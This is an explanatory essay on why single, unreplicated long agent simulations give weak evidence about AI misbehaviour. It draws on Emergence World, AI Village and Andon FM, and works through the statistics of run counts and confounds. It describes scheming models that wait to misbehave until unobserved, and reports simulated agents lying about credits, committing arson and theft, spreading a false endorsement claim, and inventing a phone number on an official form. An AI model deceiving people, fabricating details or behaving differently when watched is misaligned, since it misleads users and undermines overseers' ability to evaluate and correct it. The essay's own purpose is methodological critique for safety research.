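# Single uncontrolled runs and the replication problem in long agent simulations

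## What long agent simulations are and why they are used to look for delayed misbehaviour

A long agent simulation is an experiment in which one or more AI agents act for days, weeks or months in some setting while researchers record what they do. The setting may be a simulated town, a group chat whose members have real computers, or a small business with real customers. Early examples were short. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that Smallville, the town of chatting agents that a Stanford group built in 2023, ran for one to seven simulated days, and that Project Sid, which put large numbers of agents into Minecraft a year later, ran for four hours. Since 2025, several groups have run agents for much longer.

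Long simulations interest AI safety researchers because they can reveal misbehaviour that a short test would miss. Some misbehaviour appears only after weeks, possibly because the agent was waiting for a better moment. There are also more ordinary explanations, and researchers can seldom tell from a single run which one is correct.

### How an agent runs for weeks

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, produces text and stops. A program that keeps calling the model turns it into an agent. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools, guided by its task and by what happened in earlier rounds. The software that supplies the loop, the tools and the memory is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness.

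The FAQ for AI Village, a project in which agents share a group chat, describes one turn of the loop. The server assembles a prompt from a description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own notes, and the latest messages and actions. The model replies by choosing a tool, such as clicking at certain coordinates or sending a message to the group. The server performs that action, takes a screenshot, adds it to a new prompt and calls the model again. A run is a continuous series of these turns, for one agent or a group, from a starting state to a stop.

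The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, are usually the same on day 90 of a simulation as on day 1, and the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Only text and the state of the environment carry over, such as files, emails, a bank balance and the effects of other agents' actions. So if an agent with an unchanged model starts to act differently in its third month, either something in its prompts has changed or chance has played a part, since models usually pick their words with some randomness.

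Memory here means text that the scaffold stores and shows to the model again later. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so every scaffold has to leave some out. The agent in the original Vending-Bench saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step (a token is a word or a piece of one) and could write to three databases and search them. Agents in AI Village are prompted after every 40 actions to write down what they want to keep, and then start a fresh session with that note added to the old ones. When the notes grow too long, the agent rewrites them to be shorter.

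Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed AI Village as an outside observer and found that conclusions tend to survive in agents' summaries while the doubts attached to them drop out. An agent that later reads in its notes that it checked a document thoroughly carries on as if it had, whether or not the check was any good.

### The main projects

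The company Emergence AI built Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations and live feeds of New York weather and news. Akkil and colleagues report a study in which five of these towns, with ten agents each, ran for up to 15 days. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on a single model, and in the fifth they ran on a mixture of models.

AI Village gives its agents real computers, email accounts and internet access, and has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. It started with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich described it.

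In Andon FM, the company Andon Labs gave each of four models a radio station, with the same starting prompt, $20 and real listeners. The stations had been on air for about six months when the news site The Decoder covered them in *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

Vending-Bench, also from Andon Labs, has one agent run a vending machine in a simulation with suppliers and customers. The current version covers a simulated year, and the headline score averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

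The meaning of "long" varies among the four. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time, though one of them reached simulated day 222, because the agent could skip to the next morning with a single tool call. Months in AI Village are calendar months. The number of turns the model takes is a fairer measure than either calendar, and by that measure even Vending-Bench is a long test. A slide in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of the benchmark's makers, lists 2,000 turns for the current version and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of physical vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies.

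### The case for long runs

Emergence AI complains on its project web page, *Emergence World*, that ordinary evaluations "look like exams". A model gets a bounded task in a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours. Akkil and colleagues argue that a pass shows only that the model solved the task once. An operator wants the model to keep behaving that way for weeks, while its context fills up, its memory drifts and other agents react to it. A slight bias in how it uses tools or takes risks could compound through any of these changes. They conclude that nobody can confidently apply test results to deployed agents until someone has measured how much long-run behaviour differs from short-run behaviour.

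Backlund and Petersson made each task in their simulated vending business easy (ordering stock, setting prices, paying a $2 daily fee) so that a failure after several hundred steps would reflect trouble staying coherent rather than the difficulty of any one step. The AI Village team has a less specific aim. They want to see what culture forms over months and whether it shifts, so they rarely remove an agent.

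This is a good argument for studying behaviour that depends on accumulated history, but it is not evidence that any particular behaviour needed a long run to appear. Emergence AI describes behaviours that surfaced only after weeks of operation, but the study lasted 15 days, and Akkil and colleagues report that the five towns had visibly diverged within the first week. The five research questions in their paper concern drift, mixed populations, oversight at machine speed, emergent behaviour and early prediction. The possibility that an agent might hold back on purpose is not their main concern, and the idea comes from a separate, mostly theoretical literature.

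### Five causes of late misbehaviour

Late misbehaviour is misbehaviour first seen well into a run, whatever its cause. Suppose an agent runs a shop for 180 days and tells its first lie to a supplier on day 70. The timing could have at least five different explanations.

A first lie on day 70 may be due to chance. Suppose the agent has a constant 1% chance of lying on any given day. The chance per unit of time of a first offence, given that none has occurred yet, is called the hazard, and here it is flat. The probability of at least one lie by day *t* is 1 − 0.99^*t*, which is 1% for a one-day test, 14% for a 15-day run and 84% for the full 180 days. About half of all such agents would still have a clean record after day 68, so a first lie on day 70 would be unsurprising from an agent that was just as likely to lie on day 1. Running 180 separate one-day trials would have been as likely to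 expose it.

The agent may instead have drifted, meaning that its conduct changed gradually as memory and surroundings accumulated, without any plan to wait. Kozobarich describes a case from AI Village in which the charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool that the agents had built. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof", saved it to memory as something to mention in later outreach, and by the end of the campaign were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool. This was a serious falsehood, but it seems to have arisen without scheming, because the agents' notes grew a little more favourable as they reused them.

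A third possible explanation is that the agent had no opportunity to commit the misbehaviour before day 70. For example, an agent cannot abuse a credit line until it has one. In Emergence World, the software restricts what agents can do. They can vote only at the town hall, and about 40 tools, including punching and intimidation, appear only when an agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. A first week without misbehaviour may therefore be due to good conduct or to few agents having been shown the tools they needed to misbehave.

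Something outside the agent may also have changed. Andon Labs replaced the models behind at least two of its radio stations while they were on air, and the AI Village team usually sets a new goal every week. Even when the operators don't intervene, a live news feed can introduce an unplanned provocation. Akkil and colleagues write that they cannot cleanly attribute long-run behaviour in their town to any single internal feedback loop because of its live feeds, although they can switch those feeds off.

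Finally, the agent may have waited. Misbehaviour is deferred only if the agent could have committed it earlier but held back because it expected to gain by waiting. That reason is hard to establish from the agent's actions alone. Suppose the shop agent could have cheated a small supplier on day 20 but cheated only a large one on day 70. If it noticed the first chance and passed it up to protect its reputation until the second, it deferred. If it never noticed the first chance, it did not defer, even though the record of its actions would be the same.

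The five causes can also work together. Drift might give an agent an aim on day 40 that it conceals until day 70, and a replacement model might find its predecessor's plans in the notes and carry them out.

### Why a model with hidden aims might wait

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to get power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model has a reason to behave while people can still correct it, because showing its aims early could lead people to shut it down or retrain it. On this reasoning, it misbehaves once it expects to get away with it, and tests that it recognises as tests will find nothing.

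Carlsmith is far from certain that training produces such models. His gut estimate was a probability of about 25% for a model that has gone through standard training, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than human-level. A model has reason to wait only if several conditions hold, and one of them is that it is patient enough. In his example, a model wants gold coins over the next six months but could not escape human control for at least a year, so the prospect of escape gives it no reason to play along. Simulations have the opposite problem, because a model patient enough to wait a year for its chance would also get through 15 days in a simulated town without committing an offence.

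A model can also delay misbehaviour without having goals beyond its current task. Carlsmith notes that such a model may still hide its goals if people would otherwise shut it down halfway, and that over a long task this can look much like scheming. A run of several months is a very long task. The shop agent might postpone a fraud until its credit limit rises, even if it has no goals beyond the shop. This deferral would be worth knowing about, but it would be weak evidence that the model is a schemer in Carlsmith's sense.

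### What stands between one run and a conclusion

A researcher needs comparisons to choose among the five causes. The most useful is with a replicate, another run from the same starting state under the same conditions that differs only by chance. If the shop agent first lies around day 70 in nine replicates out of ten, something about day 70 or the events leading up to it matters. If the first lies are scattered from day 3 to day 170, a flat hazard, meaning the same chance of starting to lie each day, looks more likely. Researchers can run replicates of Vending-Bench because the whole simulation is software, but not of AI Village, because nobody can restore the internet and its users to their state on 1 April 2025.

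Without replicates, the main danger is a confound, something that changed together with the supposed cause and could explain the result instead. In a single run, time passes while other things change too, so their effects are hard to separate. If an agent began lying in the tenth week, when it also had a new goal and a longer memory file, we can't tell from the timing alone whether the lying was caused by the time elapsed, the goal or the memory file.

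Single long runs tend to share five weaknesses. First, there are few runs, often one per condition, though each contains many thousands of actions. Second, developers upgrade models and rewrite scaffolds during the run, which is reasonable in a public project but a problem in an experiment. Third, the people running the simulation may alter it after the start by giving a hint, making a repair or refusing to let an agent send an email. Any such act is called operator intervention. Fourth, early chance events shape what the run later settles into, a property called path dependence. It is strong here because the agents read their own notes, so an odd remark on day 2 can still be in the prompt on day 50. Fifth, the runs are expensive, which is largely why there are so few. The AI Village team estimates that its run costs on the order of $10,000 a month.

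## Counting the independent observations

The number of runs a researcher needs depends on what they want to claim. The shop agent in the earlier example first lied to a supplier on day 70. From that run, someone might claim that such an agent can lie to suppliers, that it will lie in a certain share of runs, or that it lies more often than the same agent would if it ran on a rival model.

The claim that an agent can lie is an existence claim, so one well-documented case establishes it. The researcher has to show from the logs that the agent lied and that no operator or software fault produced the false statement. The claim would then hold even if the agent were honest in a hundred other runs.

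"This happens at rate *p*" is a claim about all the runs that could have started from the same state. To support it, a researcher needs replicates and a definition of the offence fixed before reading the logs. The claim "Model A does it more than model B" requires replicates of both models, and the researcher has to show that the models differ by more than the chance variation between runs of a single model.

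### The case for a sample of one

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, defends running a task only once. It uses "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, that evaluators run once or a few times and judge mainly by reading the agent's logs. Its examples include AI Village and the office shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run.

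They accept that such work is hard to reproduce and that each evaluation has a sample size of one, but answer that large samples serve a different purpose. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks estimates how well an agent does on average. Someone preparing for what agents will soon do at scale needs to know the best agents can do now, given a generous budget and some human help with incidental obstacles. A single success is enough to show that. Large samples are also unaffordable, since an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude write just one C compiler.

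Their own first experiment is the best example of the argument. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether the review had finished. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find credentials the team had already given it. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing. One run was enough to justify the warning, because even an agent that succeeded only one time in ten would be useful to a spammer.

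Kapoor and colleagues also concede that open-world evaluations cannot rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They add that awareness of being tested is most troublesome when the evaluator wants to measure alignment, because a model might change its behaviour strategically. This awareness hardly matters in a capability test, because an agent that published the app was able to publish it, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

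### Why one run reveals less about propensity

A propensity is how often a model does something across the situations and histories it might encounter. Kapoor and colleagues' reasoning works well for capabilities but not for propensities.

An agent that publishes an app on its tenth run, after nine failures, has shown that it can do so, and someone measuring capability can ignore the failures. A propensity is a frequency, so the nine earlier runs count as much as the tenth. A reader who hears only about the tenth learns almost nothing about how often the agent publishes the app.

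A clean run, meaning one without offences, is also more ambiguous than a successful one, because an agent can pass a test of its honesty by pretending but can't get an app through Apple's review that way. A clean run might come from a well-behaved model, from luck, or from a model that recognised the test. If the model were a schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes, each extra clean run would raise the researcher's confidence even though the model was only pretending to be well-behaved.

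Finally, a rate applies only to the conditions that produced it. The prompt in Emergence World tells agents that they have a need called influence, which decays, and lists punching and intimidating other agents among the ways to restore it. It adds that physical violence is criminal. Even a hundred replicates would measure only how often a model turns to violence when its prompt suggests it.

In the App Store run, Apple's form required a telephone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking for the real one. Kapoor and colleagues noticed only when they later reviewed the logs. They had told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count its unnecessary requests for help, and they suspect that knowing it was an evaluation may have been one reason it invented the number. The run shows that an agent on this model can put false details on an official form, but not how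 often this happens or whether it would have happened under different instructions.

### What a few runs can rule out

Some arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose that each run has the same chance *p* of containing at least one offence, and that the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs in a row are clean is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. If *p* were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving gives

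*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After one clean run, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate, at 95% confidence, is 95%. A model that misbehaves in nine runs out of ten has a 10% chance of producing a clean run. That is above the 5% cutoff, so one clean run cannot rule out a misbehavior rate of 90%.

The same reasoning gives a one-sided lower bound on *p* when every run contains an offence. With a single run, the bound is 5%, because a smaller *p* would produce an offence less than one time in twenty. With *n* runs, it is 0.05^(1/*n*).

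| Number of runs | Upper bound on *p* if no run has an offence | Lower bound on *p* if every run has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

Dividing one long run into smaller units does not lower the upper bound on the chance of an offence in a similar run. Ten agents living for 15 days make 150 agent-days. If all 150 are clean, the upper bound on the offence rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or about 2% per agent-day, compared with 95% per run when the whole run counts as one observation. But at a rate of 2% per agent-day, the chance of at least one offence during the run is 1 − 0.98^150, which is again about 95%. The 2% figure also assumes that the agent-days are independent, which is hard to believe of agents who share a town.

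These bounds assume that the researcher would detect every offence. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a long task's logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so nobody reads them in full and no automated search is sure to catch everything. If reviewers catch an offence in only half of the runs that contain one, the upper bound doubles. Ten apparently clean runs then give an upper bound of 52% instead of 26%, and a single apparently clean run gives no bound. Ordinary software errors can also hide offences. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for deception in their towns, sending it 50 actions at a time. When a call failed, the software recorded all 50 as not deceptive, which happened four times each in the Claude and Grok towns.

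### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose every run of model A contains an offence and no run of model B does. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the two models were the same. With four runs of each model, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight runs contain offences. Only two of the 70 put all the offences in one model's runs, so the two-sided probability is 2/70, or 0.029, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With three runs each, the probability is 2/20, or 0.10. With one run each, it is 2/2, or 1, so even the most extreme result is no evidence of a difference.

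Four runs each is therefore the smallest equal-sized design that can pass, and only if the separation is perfect. If one of model B's four runs also contains an offence, the probability rises to 0.14. Five runs each can still pass with one such exception (0.048). Comparing four models takes six pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for these lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083. Five runs per model just meet this threshold if the separation is perfect (0.0079), so the smallest such study has 20 runs. Vending-Bench's five runs per model would be just enough, but running a 15-day town simulation that many times would be much harder.

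The test above uses only whether a run contained an offence, but the number of offences holds more information. If three runs of one model gave 640, 683 and 710 offences and three runs of another gave none, most people would conclude that the models differ without waiting for a fourth run. But that evidence is strong because 640, 683 and 710 are close together. A researcher with one run per model can't estimate how much runs of the same model vary, however large the gap between the two models' counts.

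### Five towns with one reported run each

Emergence World is a good test of this reasoning because it has produced large numbers from few runs. Akkil and colleagues put the same ten characters into each of five towns, with the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources. For example, Kade is a risk researcher and Flora a resource strategist in every town. An agent's energy decays constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more through contests in which the other agents vote on its achievements. The agents can also vote to remove one another.

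The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the designers gave the agents tools for punching each other, stealing credits and setting buildings on fire in order to create moral dilemmas. The table combines the survival figures and offence counts from Akkil and colleagues' May 2026 launch post with the deceptions they later confirmed against the town's financial ledger and other records.

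| Town | Model behind the agents | Agents alive at the end | Offences in the launch post | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | All four models | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 |

These results are solid evidence that the behaviours they report can occur. Gemini 3 Flash agents can repeatedly burn buildings in a town whose rules call it an extreme crime. GPT-5-mini agents can die out while breaking almost no rules, because they neglect to keep themselves alive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents can have no recorded crimes while telling their neighbours that they have no credits and are about to shut down, when the ledger shows that they do have credits.

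The largest number in the last column of the table, 18 deceptions in the Claude town, includes some episodes more than once. The automated classifier raised 29 flags there, all from the tenth day onwards, and Akkil and colleagues set aside 11 because the agents had declared them as experiments in spreading false claims. They estimate that the 29 flags amount to about six episodes, since one plea sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions. All of these episodes took place in a single run of one town, among agents who could read each other's messages.

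Gemini's 683 offences come from one history too. Offences provoke other offences, so we can't use the usual rule of thumb for independent events, which would put the uncertainty at only about 26 in either direction, the square root of the count. In the Grok town, for example, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first evening and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor responded with a threat. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules. If Blackbox had not thrown the first punch, some of the later offences would probably not have occurred, and the total might have been quite different, but we can't tell how different from a single total.

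### Ten agents in one town count as about two

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, because people from the same village or school resemble one another. Suppose that a run has *m* agents, that their offence counts each have variance σ², and that the counts of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is *m*σ² for the agents taken separately plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

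(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For independent agents, the variance of the mean would be σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of agents by it gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten agents are as informative as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

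At a correlation of 0.1, the agents would count as five independent observations, and at 0.9 as barely more than one. Adding agents has a limited benefit because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A town of a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.5 would count as two.

Nobody knows the correlation in Emergence World. It measures how much more agents resemble others in the same run than agents in another run of the same configuration, so estimating it takes several runs. It is probably high because all ten agents run on one model in four of the towns, and agents in every town receive nearly the same instructions, react to each other and see the same events, such as building fires. Whether the correlation is 0.3 or 0.8, the effective number of agents in a town is closer to one than to ten.

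The correction also applies only to claims about individual agents. For claims about towns, such as "a population of Grok agents collapses within a week", each run is one observation, no matter how many agents it contains.

### Two arsonists and a quarrel in the mixed town

The study's most ambitious claim comes from the mixed town, where three of the ten agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Akkil and colleagues report that agents in this town behaved differently from other agents on the same model in a single-model town, and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. They call this normative drift.

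Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences that the paper counts in this town, or 91%. The third, Anchor, committed three. Per action, Flora offended about 13 times as often as Anchor, although they ran on the same model in the same town under the same rules. They had different roles and different early experiences, and nobody can separate these influences because models were allocated to roles only once. The town therefore offers three agents as evidence of how Gemini 3 Flash behaves alongside other models, and two of them offended often while the third rarely did.

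There is even less evidence for the change reported for Claude. Of the two Claude agents, Lovely committed no offences and Kade committed three, all on day 10 and all against Flora. By then Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade sent one threat listing these grievances, then stole credits from Flora twice. In their launch post, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude-based agents took up intimidation and theft, though only Kade did, and suggest that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

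Kade also existed in the Claude town, where it took 1,826 actions without an offence. In the mixed town it took 4,122. If three offences were spread at random over all 5,948 actions, the chance of all three falling in the mixed town would be (4,122/5,948)³, or 33%. Pooling all the Claude agents would make the contrast look stronger, because the other nine in the Claude town also committed no offences. But it would still count three acts in one quarrel as three separate events, although they are better counted as one.

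A simpler explanation than a change of norms is that Kade retaliates when someone destroys its home and otherwise keeps the law. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so an agent like this would produce the observed record in both towns without having learned anything from anyone. A replicate in which Flora burned nothing would help to tell the two explanations apart, and so would one in which an arsonist appeared in the Claude town.

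With one run, it is easy to find an explanation for a change in either direction. Grok agents offended in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall to a "low-violation majority" around the Grok agents, yet they describe the two Claude agents in the same mixed town as exposed to a "high-violation majority". The 0.4% figure is based on ten offences, nine by Blackbox and one by Anvil, while the third Grok agent committed none.

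The shape of the offence curve has a similar problem. The mixed town's total rose steeply and then levelled off, which the paper treats as the main evidence for normative drift. It suggests that the behaviour had either saturated or been restrained from within the population. In the earlier post, Akkil and colleagues mention that the curve flattened when seven of the ten agents died. Dead agents commit no offences, so a curve of offences per living agent would have been more informative.

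### 352 offences or 237

The launch post gives 352 offences for the mixed town and the paper gives 237, about a third fewer. The paper does not mention the earlier figure. Both documents report three survivors, so they probably describe the same run.

A change of definition is one possible cause. In their code repository, Akkil and colleagues describe the indicator as covering crime, arson, theft and intimidation, but the paper restricts it to punches, thefts and arson that succeeded. Dropping intimidation would lower the total, but the paper's lower figure of 237 still includes at least one act of intimidation. It counts three offences by Kade, and an appendix identifies one of them as a threat.

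Failed attempts might also explain the discrepancy, since the paper excludes them and it is unclear from the post whether its count does too. The appendix lists 56 arsons by Flora, but the breakdown of the 237 offences lists 28, exactly half. A rule for filtering or removing duplicates might explain both gaps, but this is a guess. The automated classifier's raw output does not settle the cause, because its total of 600 for this town includes attempts and diary entries that mention a crime.

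The count can fall by a third without explanation, so it should not be used to say that one town was twice as violent as another. The drop does not affect claims that something happened at all, because Flora plainly burned a great many buildings.

### What "several times" is worth

Akkil and colleagues respond to most of this. They write that they ran each configuration several times, and that specific numbers varied between runs but each town's qualitative behaviour was consistent. The published figures come from one representative run per town.

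This reply deserves some weight. If repeated runs of the Claude town stayed peaceful and repeated runs of the Gemini town did not, the two are unlikely to swap places in another attempt, so the contrast between them is probably real. But how much weight the reply deserves depends on numbers that the paper leaves out. "Several" could mean three runs or five. With three runs of each model, an outcome that occurred every time could still have a chance per run as low as 37%, and a perfect separation between the two models has a Fisher probability of 0.10. With five, the figures are 55% and 0.008.

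The agreement across the unpublished runs is agreement on labels, such as "collapse" or "stable deliberative governance". The authors assigned these labels themselves, using a rubric they describe as intentionally coarse, and the labels do not always fit it. The rubric defines collapse as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the 15 days are over, which describes both the GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town, where three of ten agents survived. Yet the paper labels the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", which the rubric reserves for towns with an intact population. If the labels are this loose for the five published runs, agreement on them across the unpublished runs is weak evidence. A second rater who did not know which model was behind each town would make it stronger, and the authors plan to report how well a language model's labels agree with theirs.

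The reply covers only the broad outcome of each town. It doesn't imply that an agent running on Claude retaliated in every run of the mixed town, or in any run besides the published one. The study's argument about normative drift depends on its most memorable episodes, which are still single events.

Readers cannot check the reply. The paper promises logs only for the representative runs and does not explain how those runs were chosen. In mid-June 2026 the repository of Akkil and colleagues still listed as "coming soon" both the tool-call data from the five towns and a second season with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither release would add a replicate to the first season, because the data cover one run per town and the new models are new conditions. A table with one row for each completed run, listing survivors and offences by type, would be far more useful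 and would fit on a page.

### From illustration to ranking

Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about model rankings, and in their limitations section they ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal rather than as causal claims about the models. The launch post has a similar disclaimer.

However, the introduction calls the work a "controlled study" in which only the underlying model varied. The definition of the offence indicator also makes a causal claim, stating that a high count under identical rules can be attributed to the model rather than the environment. "Controlled" is accurate in the sense that the designers held the roles, rules and tools constant, which removes other systematic differences between the towns. But it doesn't remove chance variation, and with one reported run per town, a reader cannot tell how much of the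 gap between two towns is due to chance.

The disclaimer got little attention in the press. In its headline, *Fortune*'s *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest and reported that Grok had gone extinct within four days. The article mentions neither the repeated runs nor the researchers' refusal to rank models. It also omits that Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are cheap variants. The researchers chose them to save money and warn that they may behave differently from the same companies' flagship models. In Germany, heise's *Research simulation* treated the towns as a guide to how each model would rule the world and repeated the figure of more than 350 crimes for the mixed town.

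The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, makes a more modest claim. Its machine-written summary reports that agents in the simulation committed arson, theft and violence, and that this raises concerns about deploying autonomous AI in the real world. Those concerns require only that such behaviour can occur, which a single run can support.

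## Checking what changed in the model or scaffold during the run

A behaviour that first appears in the tenth week of a run may come from something the operators changed in the ninth. To check this, a researcher can list every change with its date and compare those dates with when the behaviour first appeared. This comparison rules out any change made after the behaviour began, but it is much less useful for confirming that an earlier change caused it.

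Andon FM, a set of four AI-run radio stations, is a good case to practise on because Andon Labs published the dates of many of the changes. The main record is the company's *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026). Each agent buys songs, plans a schedule, writes and voices commentary, searches the web, answers listeners and manages its own money. In the shared prompt, the agents were told to develop a radio personality and turn a profit, and that as far as they knew they would broadcast forever.

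### Building the timeline

The list should cover anything that could alter what the model receives or how it responds:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the system prompt and the tools
- the way the scaffold stores and trims memory
- messages from operators
- outside events that the agent could learn about
- faults at the company that serves the model
- changes in how the researchers measure the behaviour

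Each entry needs a date, preferably with a time, and a note of which agents the change affected. A change that affected only some of them is especially useful, because the others serve as a comparison.

A daily count of the behaviour, divided by the number of broadcasts or other opportunities for it that day, shows whether it rose suddenly, rose gradually or had been present at a low level all along, which the date of its first sighting alone cannot show.

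The table below is a timeline of this kind for Andon FM. Most of it comes from Andon Labs' post. The date of the March broadcast comes from The Decoder, and the date of the public launch comes from Shimabukuro (2026), which summarises a later Andon Labs post and was written with help from ChatGPT.

| Date | Known change | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 December 2025 | Claude station starts on Haiku 4.5, Gemini station on Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini's first shows are warm and conversational |
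| About 14 December | | Gemini pairs historical disasters with ironic songs |
| 17 December | Gemini 3 Flash replaces Gemini 3 Pro | Corporate jargon follows |
| 6 January 2026 | | Gemini first uses "Stay in the manifest" |
| 8 January | News from Minneapolis | Claude turns to political activism |
| 14 January | | Gemini uses the catchphrase 229 times in a day |
| February to late April | | Gemini follows one template in about 99% of its commentary |
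| 4 March | | Claude gives a long broadcast about its working conditions |
| 30 April | New models at the Claude, GPT and Gemini stations | Gemini's template is still there on the new model's first day |
| 2 May | Grok 4.3 takes over the Grok station | Few of Grok's messages contain speech |
| Unstated, before 13 May | All four stations move to a new scaffold | |
| 14 May | Public launch | Thousands of listeners arrive |

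A behaviour that starts soon after a change may have done so by coincidence. Suppose that a run of 150 days contains six logged changes, and that a behaviour starts on a random day, unrelated to any of them. The chance that it starts on the same day as a change is 6/150, or 4%. The chance that it starts within a week of one is up to 28%, and within three weeks it can exceed 80%. A same-day match is therefore some evidence of a connection, but a match within three weeks is almost none. Even a same-day match is weaker evidence if the researcher searched for one across many behaviours, because someone who tracks ten unrelated behaviours has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one same-day match.

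### The Gemini station and its catchphrase

In its first week, the Gemini agent introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with a story about George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden. About 96 hours after launch, it had moved on to mass tragedies. It described the 1970 Bhola cyclone, gave an estimate of 500,000 dead, and played "Timber" by Pitbull and Ke$ha. Its recorded reasoning shows it chose the song because the lyrics are about things falling down.

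The agent's conduct changed noticeably within days while it was still running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the model swap on 17 December cannot explain that change. This makes the effect of the swap harder to measure, because the only baseline is the week before it, when the agent's behaviour was already changing.

Andon Labs dates the broadcasts' corporate jargon, such as "structural recalibration" and "high-velocity breakthroughs", to the model swap. The swap is a plausible cause of the jargon, but the catchphrase is harder to explain this way because it first appeared 20 days later, on 6 January. If the swap had been enough to produce the catchphrase, it should have appeared in December. Its use rose to 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 by 14 January, or about once every six minutes.

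The speed of the rise suggests that the agent was copying itself. A model is more likely to write a phrase that already appears many times in its prompt, and each repetition adds another copy to the next prompt. Gemini 3 Flash may be more prone to this loop than Gemini 3 Pro. In that case, the rise would not have happened without the swap, but the accumulated text caused much of it. This explanation depends on whether the scaffold included the agent's own recent broadcasts in its prompt, and how many.

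A simple check would be to search everything the scaffold sent to the model before 6 January for the word "manifest". The agent later had a 5 a.m. show called "The Operational Manifest", and if that title was in the schedule before the catchphrase appeared, the catchphrase may have come from it. If the word came from a tool's output, the fault would be in the scaffold.

### What a new model inherits

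By February the agent was rotating through eight show names tied to the time of day, and nearly every piece of commentary had the same paragraph structure and sign-off. Andon Labs took Gemini 3 Flash off the air on 28 April and started Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30 April, and the commentary still followed the same template on the new model's first day.

The new model inherited what the old one left, which at a radio station can include the schedule, the music library and a record of past shows. A model that finds a 6 p.m. slot called "The Pulse Grid" in the schedule will probably fill it with a show that fits the name. It has no way to detect that the previous model had been repeating itself.

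A swap therefore does not reset a run, so not everything that happens afterward should be attributed to the new model. Its first days show how it behaves with four and a half months of another model's habits in the text it inherits. To separate the two influences, a researcher would need to run each model both with the inherited text and from a fresh start. The station ran both models only with the inherited text. Starting fresh, Gemini 3.1 Pro might never have invented such a template, or it might have invented a similar one by the end of May.

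After a model swap, a habit that stops is more informative than one that survives. Either the inherited text or a tendency shared by the two models could explain a habit that survives. But if a habit stops while the text is still in the prompt, something new must have overcome the text, and the new model is an obvious candidate. This reasoning only works if the text was still in the prompt, so the timeline should record what happened to the agent's memory at each swap.

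Inheritance also affects claims about deferred misbehaviour. If the Gemini station had committed its first fraud on 3 May, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have been waiting since December to commit it, because it had been there for only three days. It might have found a plan or a useful falsehood in the notes, so the researcher would need to read them.

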